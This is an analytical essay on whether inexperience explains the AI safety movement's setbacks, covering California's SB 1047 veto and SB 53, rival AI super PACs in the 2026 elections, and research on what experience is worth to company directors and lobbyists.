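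This circumstantial evidence shows that opponents of the bill had access to Newsom, but not what they told him or whether it changed his mind. Politicians often agree with their donors before receiving any money, and Newsom may have sincerely feared for an industry the state's economy depends on. The stated reason and the reported motives may both be partly true, because a governor under pressure from allies will look for the best argument for their side.

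### Would more experience have got it signed?

In 2023, the first year of the legislative session that included SB 1047, Newsom vetoed 51 of the 381 Senate bills that reached him, or about 13%, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2024). That rate is a reasonable first estimate of the chance of a veto when all we know about a bill is that it passed both houses. Supporters were therefore not naive to hope for a signature, but vetoes are common enough that one needs no special explanation.

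The veto rate does not measure how likely a veto was for SB 1047, because most of those 381 bills did not have Google, Meta, OpenAI and Pelosi against them. The rate also does not separate experienced campaigns from inexperienced ones, and veterans lose bills to vetoes too. The first entry in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), for example, is a bill on converting vehicles to zero emissions by Anthony Portantino, a long-serving senator.

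The prediction markets' 33% chance of a signature is a better guide, because traders knew who opposed the bill and what Newsom had said about it. It implies a 67% chance of a veto for the campaign as it was run. Suppose a more experienced campaign would have raised the chance of a signature to 50%. The excess-risk ratio would then be (0.67 − 0.50) / 0.67, or about one quarter, and inexperience would probably not have been necessary for the veto. For inexperience to be the more likely explanation, better preparation would have had to raise the chance of a signature above two thirds. An earlier meeting with start-ups or a cleaner first draft would probably not have raised it that far, because the companies, the donors and Pelosi would have kept their positions.

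The legislature could have overridden the veto with two thirds of each house. The bill had won 30 votes in the Senate, where an override needed 27, but only 48 in the Assembly, where it needed 54. Fifteen Assembly members had not voted, so the other six votes could in theory have come from them. The legislature did not hold an override vote. Members who back a bill are often unwilling to humiliate a governor of their own party over it, and nothing suggests that more experienced sponsors could have changed that.

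One supporter partly conceded the charge of inexperience when he explained the defeat. He wrote that the bill's opponents had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety movement had hardly existed that long and cared about too many other things to get involved in recall elections. This is inexperience in one sense, since relationships with politicians take years to build. But hiring a veteran lobbyist in February 2024 would not have supplied a decade of favours and donations. The campaign mostly lacked power, although a group that had entered state politics earlier might have had more.

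Experience could have made the largest difference by changing what the bill's supporters aimed for. A lobbyist who doubted that Newsom would sign the whole bill might have advised Wiener to keep only the whistleblower protections and the published safety plans, which would have made the law weaker but more likely to be signed. There is some evidence that Newsom would have accepted this version. The report he commissioned after the veto came out in June 2025 and called for whistleblower protection and transparency, according to Johnson in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, and by then Wiener was carrying a new bill, SB 53. But the report did not exist in the summer of 2024, and supporters who believed that the full bill was already a compromise could point to favorable votes in both houses.

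## State AI laws and election campaigns after the veto, 2025 to 2026

The two years after the veto offer a partial test of whether inexperience was the main reason for the advocates' defeats. If it was, the same people should have done better as they learned, and at first sight they did. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Scott Wiener. Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of the second.

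### A narrower bill from the same author

SB 1047 would have prescribed how developers handle severe risks, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose the approach they have chosen. Two staff reports for legislators give the details: the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (July 2025) and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (September 2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
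|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of "reasonable care" | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a transparency report |
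| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | From 2026 | None |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% (June 2024 text) | $1 million per violation |
| Supervision | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing agencies |

SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections from SB 1047 and the proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A large developer can be penalised for breaking its own published plan, but the company decides what the plan contains, and the penalty is small. Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million, excluding labour, could have brought a $10 million penalty.

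Wiener's side gave up more while SB 53 was in the legislature. In July the privacy committee's amendments called for annual outside audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. By September the bill had dropped the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million. The attorney general could no longer update the definition of a large developer, and the state's technology department could only recommend changes to it. The bill became stricter in one way, by defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths instead of more than 100.

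SB 53 still covers models based on the computing power used to train them, which was Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, and it puts its heaviest duties on an even smaller group of companies. He may have minded a computing threshold less in a law about disclosure, or the threshold may never have been his real reason for the veto. Either way, a better definition of a covered model would probably not have saved SB 1047.

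Newsom had changed his mind, but support in the legislature was about the same as before. The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047.

### What had changed besides experience

After the veto, Newsom set up an expert group with three leaders. One was Fei-Fei Li, whose opposition to SB 1047 had been cited by politicians arguing against the bill. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, he said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. By July his bill followed the group's June report on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. The sponsors admitted that the report did not endorse any bill, but their letter of support matched each of its recommendations to a clause in SB 53.

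Wiener also worked with the governor's staff. In the signing announcement (Governor of California, 2025), he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". The campaign for SB 1047 had apparently lacked such coordination, so this is the best evidence that the advocates learned from the veto. But Newsom had made this coordination much easier by commissioning a report that indicated what he was likely to accept.

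The companies had also changed their positions. None of the AI developers that had fought SB 1047 appear on the Senate's list of opponents of SB 53, which consists of trade and business associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Some developers may have preferred to let their associations object for them, but SB 53 also required less of them. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law, and a company gives up little by accepting a rule it already claims to follow. The bill's supporters included the California Democratic Party, the state's labour federation and the University of California.

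In the summer of 2025, Congress considered preempting state AI laws with a moratorium. The commentator Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, credits popular opposition, voiced on the right by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, with persuading 99 senators to strike it down. Congress had debated banning state rules without passing any of its own. This strengthened the case for California to act alone, an option Newsom's veto message had left open.

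All this happened within a year, so comparing the two bills cannot show how much learning contributed. Testing that would have required putting SB 53 before Newsom in 2024, or SB 1047 before him again in 2025. Wiener is also an awkward test case, because he was already an experienced legislator when he lost. By 2025 he had gained the narrower knowledge of what this governor would sign. SB 53 also aimed for less than SB 1047, so someone who thinks that only a ban on dangerous releases would help could fairly call it a second defeat.

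New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, is also mainly a transparency law. Its lead sponsor, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman with a graduate degree in computer science, so he knew both the technology and the legislature. His success fits the view that experience matters, but he also had California's example to follow, and his next campaign was less successful.

### Two networks of super PACs

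Safety-minded donors returned to elections in 2026 with far more money than they had spent in Oregon four years earlier, but this time they faced an organised opponent. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were also among its largest donors.

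*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) identifies the two veterans who ran the Leading the Future network as Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who had been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and his defeat served as a warning to other politicians not to cross the industry. Leading the Future adopted the same method of spending against a politician to deter others.

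Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its co-founder Brad Carson is a former congressman, so the safety side also had experienced people in charge. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. This account is more precise than the many reports that describe Public First as Anthropic's network.

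### The Bores primary

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Safety groups spent more than $19 million to support him, according to *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, an analysis in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. More than $13 million of this came from a Public First PAC, $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group backed by AI workers and people with links to EA.

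Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, 39.1% to 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Lasher had been Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director, and both she and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting him.

Neither side's money clearly decided the race. When Leading the Future entered in November 2025, the odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 10% for Bores and 61% for Lasher. On the eve of the vote, they were 31% and 68%. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll, and the two were within four points of each other in the May polls. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him nationally known, or he may have gained for other reasons.

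Inexperience explains little of Bores's defeat. Unlike Carrick Flynn in Oregon, he had already held office and passed a law on his main issue, and he came much closer to winning. But Lasher had the support of the party's leaders, an advantage that no campaign manager could have taken away.

Putting so much money into one race is easier to criticise, because the same decision had looked doubtful in Oregon. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the contest made campaign staff rich, drove up the price of advertisements and scared other politicians away from the subject of AI. He also reports the reply of the people who ran it, who said that abandoning Bores would have let Leading the Future build a reputation for ending careers, as Fairshake had. Later events partly support their argument. After the primary, OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.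 In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

### The November elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped shape key races.

The fullest comparison of the two networks is a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit republished as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Stan, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White, gives a lower total of $79 million for 68 House and Senate seats. The higher figures probably include other races, such as the election for governor of Florida, on which Leading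 the Future spent $2 million.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of skill, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, and the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of them. The AI industry's worst loss was in South Carolina, where two PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", beat Graham even though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

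This is the best available evidence on how experienced people fared in the same contest. Moffatt and Vlasto had long careers in politics, and their network began with more than $100 million. They nevertheless copied a method that had worked for cryptocurrency, which few voters care about, and applied it to AI, which was making voters angry. Leicht had predicted before the elections that the method would not work for AI for this reason. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems nobody had asked for.

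The safety side's successes have a similar explanation. Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both with Public First's help. So did many Democrats who ran against the technology industry without Public First's help. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Democrats won even in places like Texas because national conditions were strongly against the Republicans. Better campaigning by safety advocates may have added to the Democrats' advantage, but it did not create it.

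Valerie Foushee's case is also hard to interpret. In 2023 she dismissed dramatic AI risks as science fiction. In March 2026 she survived a primary with more than $1.6 million from a Public First PAC, and after the November election she called for federal "transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for AI. Public First's money may have influenced her, but so may three years of progress in AI or the change in her voters' mood.

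Winning seats may also not be enough to pass a law. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A well-funded opponent can still block a bill after a bad election. Money does not guarantee an ally either. In Florida, Byron Donalds took Leading the Future's help, won, and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

### Critics of the strategy

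Several critics have offered broader explanations for the movement's setbacks, most of which have little to do with inexperience. The closest is a complaint about staffing from an advocate who had lobbied Congress. He estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought advocates should outnumber researchers, because AI companies' bad incentives are already well understood and changing them takes political effort.

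People who wanted to wait had told him that the movement did not yet know which policies were robustly good, had not learned how to advocate successfully, and had too few senior politicians to staff a large campaign. The last two objections are about inexperience, which safety advocates themselves were using as a reason for delay. He replied that more academic research would not improve their chances. That seems right, since people learn lobbying mostly by doing it, but it does not mean that beginners should start with the most important bill.

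He also blamed the advocates for supporting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI without first finding Republicans who would publicly endorse its contents. Trump later revoked the order, a risk that an experienced lobbyist would have foreseen. But another participant replied that Congress had seemed unlikely to act soon, and that the order had at least made safety testing more visible. An experienced lobbyist who saw too little support in Congress for legislation might have taken the same risk.

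Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium magazine, makes almost the opposite charge. He thinks the "doomers" have been very good at gaining influence, and that organised young ideologues who work at it for decades often succeed. He objects to how they used that influence, arguing that their warnings about AI's immense power inspired the founders of OpenAI and helped DeepMind find its first investors. He expects their lobbying to likewise lead the US government to develop AI for military use instead of stopping it. He also doubts that a delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse.

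Landau-Taylor is criticising the movement's aims and its theory of how the world works. If he is right, more practice at lobbying would only make the problem worse. His history is accurate about who met whom and who invested, but it doesn't establish whether other people would have built the same systems a few years later. He says that in 2013 he asked two of the movement's leaders about this danger, and both admitted it was plausible. They had therefore considered the risk and accepted it, which is a matter of judgement more than experience.

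Readers disagreed about how much to blame incompetence. One reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the EA Forum blamed much of the damage on "poor decisions and incompetence from AI safety leaders", citing the attempt to remove Altman as an example. The same reader defended slowing AI development, arguing that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller accidents first and that a slower pace would leave more time to learn from them.

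Another dispute is about allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement has kept itself too small. Only a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, joined a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026. When 17 AI safety experts were surveyed about the field's mistakes, their main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the movement suffers from a kind of "anti-politics". He thinks it will never match the industry's money, so it needs allies who care about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres.

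Leicht opposes building a mass movement of this kind. He argues that popular movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, but nobody yet knows which AI policies will work, and the useful ones change with the technology. A campaign against extinction has no measure of progress like the falling deaths that a road safety campaign can point to when it moves from seat belts to speed limits. He therefore expects people with more popular causes to take over the movement. He also fears that politicians would dismiss real public concern once they learned that donors had organised some of it.

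The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a television producer, to run its public outreach. It parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. A professional campaign team would normally have checked a spokesman's old recordings before hiring him, so the error was avoidable, but it had little to do with the size of the movement.

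The elections gave some support to McCoy's argument, because opposition to data centres moved far more voters than fear of extinction did. They did not refute Leicht's, since it is unclear whether the new members of Congress will work on catastrophic risks or on electricity bills. Leicht would prefer a set of narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated child abuse images. Encode's founders were teenagers, which suggests that youth can be an asset to a lobbying group that claims to represent young people.

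Leicht's later complaint, in *The Flood*, is about deliberate tactics, not inexperience. In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft federal law that would have adopted the most ambitious state rules on frontier models and strengthened the federal centre that tests them. In return, it would have overridden many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the overriding of state laws and did not discuss the draft's safety benefits.

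Leicht thinks the group expected to get a better deal by waiting and did not want to lose its allies in the child safety groups and unions. He concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway, but worries that other politicians will now be afraid to propose compromises. Waiting looks more reasonable after the November results than it did when he wrote, because a more sceptical Congress may offer better terms. Congress has not yet passed the federal law that would show whether the group was right to wait.

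He blames the shortage of organisations to fund more than the existing groups. Employees of AI companies are about to become rich as their employers go public, and many will want to spend money on AI policy, but only a handful of organisations will be able to use it. He recommends founding more soon, because a new group needs time to test its messages, recruit senior staff whom policymakers in Washington already trust, and build a track record.

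## What research says experience is worth on boards and in lobbying

Leicht's advice to recruit senior staff depends on experienced people getting better results. The events at OpenAI and in Sacramento each happened only once, so they are a poor test of this, but researchers have studied thousands of company directors and lobbyists. Most of these people worked for large businesses, so some of the findings apply poorly to a charity or a new advocacy group.

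### Directors who have dismissed a chief executive

In *How Does Forced-CEO-Turnover Experience Affect Directors?*, Ellis, Guo and Mobbs (2020) found that independent directors who had been through a chief executive's dismissal were afterwards more willing to fire the heads of underperforming firms and more likely to hire a replacement from outside. They also encouraged fellow directors to attend meetings. Shareholders of struggling companies reacted well when such a director joined the board. The link between experience and firing appeared in both halves of the data when the researchers split it into even and odd years, each with more than 12,000 yearly company records.

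Directors who are readier to fire someone may not do it well, and the finding concerns companies that were performing badly. OpenAI was growing fast when its directors dismissed Sam Altman, and they complained about his honesty, not his results. A director who had learned to act on poor performance might have seen no reason to act. The preference for outsiders might not have helped either, since OpenAI's staff rejected the outsider the board appointed.

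Experience seems to help even less with choosing the successor. Boivie, Gee and colleagues (2025), in *Do boards learn to hire?*, examined 1,345 changes of chief executive between 1999 and 2020 at 900 listed American companies. For each board, they calculated the average number of earlier chief executive hirings its directors had taken part in. They measured each new chief executive's performance by the company's return on assets, adjusted for the year, the industry and the company's condition at the start.

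More experienced boards chose slightly worse chief executives. A board one standard deviation above average in experience could expect about $22 million less profit over the new chief executive's whole tenure. That is small for companies with average revenue of $1.7 billion a year, but the researchers had reason to look for an improvement and found none.

Boards whose directors had more experience of replacing a dismissed chief executive made worse choices, and that experience gave them no advantage when the current vacancy also followed a dismissal. Experience at companies with a similar strategy didn't help. The experience of the board's chair, or of its single most experienced member, made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that one experienced director can make up for the inexperience of the others. Experienced boards did better on one measure, the number of media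 awards won by the chief executives they chose.

Boivie and colleagues explain this as "superstitious learning", in which people draw confident lessons that their experience does not support. They expect it when a decision is rare, complex and specific to its circumstances, and the results are hard to measure. Choosing a chief executive fits this description. Chief executives last about seven years on average and directors about eleven, so most directors see only one or two successions at a given company. If the company then prospers, they cannot easily tell whether they chose well or the industry had a few good years.

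Other tasks give better feedback. The paper cites research suggesting that experienced recruiters are better at choosing ordinary employees, while studies of company takeovers have conflicting findings on whether practice helps. By the same reasoning, experience should have helped Effective Ventures with its annual accounts, which it had to file and have audited, far more than it would have helped OpenAI's directors replace Altman. Lobbying probably falls in between, because a lobbyist in Sacramento sees the governor sign or veto hundreds of bills a year but often has to guess why.

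In this study, directors on the average board had each taken part in a mean of 0.94 earlier hirings of a chief executive, including only 0.31 that followed a dismissal. These counts leave out companies outside the researchers' database, but they suggest that most directors of large listed companies have never replaced a chief executive whom their board dismissed. Critics are right that OpenAI's directors lacked this experience, but so did most of the people who might have served instead.

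### What a dismissal costs the directors

Neither study measures how well a board carries out a dismissal. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2023) comes closer by examining what shareholders think of the directors afterwards. For directors who helped force out a chief executive at one company, it looks at the next vote on their seats at other companies, where the dismissal had little effect on the business.

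Shareholders at the second company withheld 1.20 percentage points more of their votes from these directors than from comparable ones, an increase of about a fifth over the average of 6.1%. This was larger than the increase after a financial restatement or a shareholder lawsuit, and about half the increase after a bankruptcy. To check whether shareholders were just annoyed that a crisis elsewhere had distracted the director, the researchers looked at sudden deaths of chief executives, which also take up directors' time. These had no such effect.

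Shareholders punished a chief executive's dismissal when the board had monitored the executive poorly, reacted late to trouble, fired them in the most productive years of their tenure, or had no successor. OpenAI's board could have faced several of these complaints, but directors of large listed companies evidently make the same mistakes often enough for researchers to compare cases. Von Meyerinck and colleagues give the example of the chipmaker Intel, whose board told its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, to retire or be removed, and then appointed two interim co-chief executives because it had no permanent successor.

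Outcome bias may explain part of the penalty, since shareholders vote after seeing how a dismissal turned out. But the researchers found no type of dismissal that improved a director's reputation. Directors who forced out a chief executive were also more likely to stop serving on boards altogether, and those who continued tended to find new seats at smaller, less prestigious firms.

An experienced director who knows this has a personal reason to leave a difficult chief executive alone. This can be reconciled with the finding that practice makes directors readier to fire, because Ellis and colleagues found that directors who keep the head of a failing company lose even more opportunities than those who fire one. At a company as successful as OpenAI, a director would probably not have lost opportunities by doing nothing. A veteran with the same information might therefore have been less likely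 to vote for the dismissal. Critics usually have a different benefit of experience in mind, and this one would not be a benefit if the directors were right about Altman.

### Directors with many board seats

General board experience is easier to measure than experience with dismissals, because researchers can count board seats. They typically call a director "busy" if he or she sits on three or more boards. A board is busy if more than half its directors are, as CFA Institute (2013) explains.

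Directors who sit on many boards look like poor overseers at established companies. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, which covers American industrial firms from 1989 to 1995, found lower profitability and lower market values relative to book value where most outside directors were busy. These firms were also less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Sitting on many boards was thus associated with less willingness to dismiss, whereas having been through a dismissal was associated with more, so "board experience" is too broad a term to predict what a director will do in a crisis.

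Young companies seem to benefit from busy directors, meaning those who sit on several boards. In *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2011), Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan studied companies that had recently gone public. Of those backed by venture capital, 49% had busy boards. The busy directors were more experienced, better qualified and better connected than the others, and the researchers found no evidence that they harmed the firms. One executive praised a director who served on 19 other boards because, whatever problem came up, he "has seen it before and usually more than once". In the published version, the researchers report that busy boards add value at all but the most established firms, with the smallest benefit at Forbes 500 companies.

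They attribute the difference to what companies need. A newly listed firm wants advice because it has little experience of public markets, and well-connected directors can give that advice quickly. A mature firm needs someone to watch its managers, which takes time. OpenAI was a young company, but its charity's board existed largely to watch the managers, so the evidence from mature firms may be more relevant. After the crisis, OpenAI added three directors who all sat on other companies' boards. These studies suggest the new directors would be useful advisers, but give little reason to expect closer oversight of Altman.

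Both results could partly reflect which directors end up at which firms. Many busy directors at young companies are venture capitalists who chose to invest in them, so those companies may do well because the investors pick promising firms or because their money helps. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* also found that busy directors were more likely to leave a board after the company did badly. A director who leaves failing companies early has a more impressive list of current positions than one who stays to deal with the trouble.

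### What a lobbyist's contacts are worth

Lobbying offers an unusually good way to separate skill from the contacts that people often mistake for it, because American firms must report how much each client pays and which lobbyists did the work. Between 1998 and 2008, former congressional staff brought in about $350,000 a year each, compared with $170,000 for lobbyists who had never worked for the federal government. The former staff may have brought in more because they were more talented to begin with, had learned how Congress works, or knew the right people.

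Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found a way to isolate the last of these. They asked what happens to lobbyists who used to work for a senator when that senator leaves office. Such lobbyists understand Congress as well as they did the day before, but they have lost a friend in power. The researchers used this equation:

R_it = α_i + βP_it + θX_it + γ_tpc + ε_it

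R is the logarithm of the revenue from lobbyist i's contracts in half-year t. P is the number of serving members of Congress for whom the lobbyist once worked, so it drops when one of them leaves, and β is the value of having such a contact. The constant α is different for each lobbyist and covers talent, education and anything else about the person that does not change. X stands for things that do change, such as years of experience as a lobbyist, and θ for their effects. The term γ allows for good and bad periods for lobbyists connected to each party and each chamber of Congress, and ε is whatever remains unexplained.

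Lobbyists lost 24% of their revenue on average when the senator they had worked for left office, or about $182,000 a year for a typical practice. An earlier version of the study by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that revenue had not been declining beforehand, fell in the first half-year after the senator left, and was still about 20% lower three years later. Allowing for the lobbyists' years of experience hardly changed the estimate. A House member's departure made no clear difference on average.

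The loss also depended on how powerful the politician had been. It was 36% for lobbyists whose senator had sat on the Finance Committee, 31% for those whose senator had sat on the Appropriations Committee, and 35% for those connected to a member of the House Ways and Means Committee. All three committees deal with taxes or spending. The researchers found no significant loss for lobbyists whose politician had sat on none of the main budget committees.

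Part of what looks like a lobbyist's experience is therefore access to one person, which ends when that person leaves office. But lobbyists whose senator left office kept about three quarters of their revenue. Skill, a good reputation, or friendships with other politicians and staff may each explain much of this, but the study does not show how much each contributed.

Earlier research discussed by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues is mixed on whether expertise or connections matter more in lobbying. Surveys of lobbyists suggested that knowledge of policy and procedure mattered more, though lobbyists have an interest in being seen as experts. Bertrand and colleagues used campaign contributions to identify connections and found that lobbyists tend to change subjects when the politicians they are connected to change committees. Lobbyists who mainly sold expertise would have more reason to stay with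 the same subject.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of success. It shows what clients were willing to pay for, but Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that clients got the laws they wanted. Clients presumably expect something for their money, but a company may pay a well-connected lobbyist mainly to keep it informed.

A new advocacy group can hire people who already have some of the relationships it has not had time to build. The sponsors of SB 1047, for example, could have hired a former aide to Governor Newsom, though the bill's opponents had more money to hire such people. Contacts may also be worth less in AI policy than in the study, where the measurable losses involved committees that control taxes and spending.

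Advocates can rely less on contacts if they supply expertise to politicians who already agree with them and whose busy offices lack it. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues discuss a theory that interest groups mainly lobby in this way, and the AI fellows whom safety-minded donors funded in Congress fit it. But the researchers think their own results fit better with theories in which connections help people trade favours or pass on information. Those theories seem closer to the problem of persuading a reluctant governor.

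### Why age is a poor substitute for experience

Older people have usually had more practice, but they also tend to have more contacts, more money and a better-known name. If a study found that older directors or lobbyists did better, any of these could be the reason. The calculation for lobbyists shows why the distinction matters. It compares the same people before and after their senator left, and they earned less afterwards even though they were slightly older and had slightly more practice.

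Age is an especially weak guide to how much practice someone has had at rare tasks. A 60-year-old director may have helped replace only one chief executive, who retired on schedule. Tasha McCauley was much younger but had already helped Effective Ventures through a crisis.

Older professionals are also the ones who stayed in their profession. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found that directors who take part in a forced dismissal are more likely to leave the profession. Lobbyists are likewise more likely to leave theirs after losing a senator they were connected to. Comparing the remaining veterans with a board of newcomers therefore exaggerates how much people learn from experience, because the veterans' less successful contemporaries have already left, while some of the newcomers have yet to drop out.

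The same filtering affects who gets which job. Troubled companies may be especially likely to look for directors who have fired someone before, which would make those directors' later results look bad. In the data of Boivie and colleagues, boards with more experience of replacing a dismissed chief executive were more likely to be filling a vacancy left by another dismissal. The researchers allowed for this but could not allow for every difference between troubled and healthy companies, so their finding that experience slightly harms a board's choices may be too pessimistic.

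### From listed companies to a charity's board

The research on listed companies assumes that directors want the business to do well financially. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* makes this assumption explicit in a mathematical model of how directors decide. The directors in the model own shares, so they care whether the chief executive is able. Each has some private information about the chief executive's ability, and they discuss it before voting on whether to fire the chief executive. A director who votes to fire and loses may face retaliation from the chief executive.

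The fear of retaliation applies equally to a charity, but the financial motive does not. A chief executive who brought in less money but told the directors more might have been a better choice for OpenAI's mission, even though that choice would count as a failure if judged by return on assets.

In the model, the decision also depends on the cost and probability of finding a good replacement. Experience could help directors judge these more accurately, and almost any organisation needs a successor when its chief executive leaves. But an experienced director does not necessarily have a better candidate available, particularly when the staff want the old chief executive back.

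The largest difference between listed companies and OpenAI is who can undo the board's decision. Shareholders elect the directors of a listed company, so an experienced director learns to consider their reaction before firing anyone. At OpenAI, the staff and Microsoft forced the reversal, though neither had a vote. A director who had learned the job at ordinary companies would probably have thought to call the largest investor, but might have underestimated the staff.
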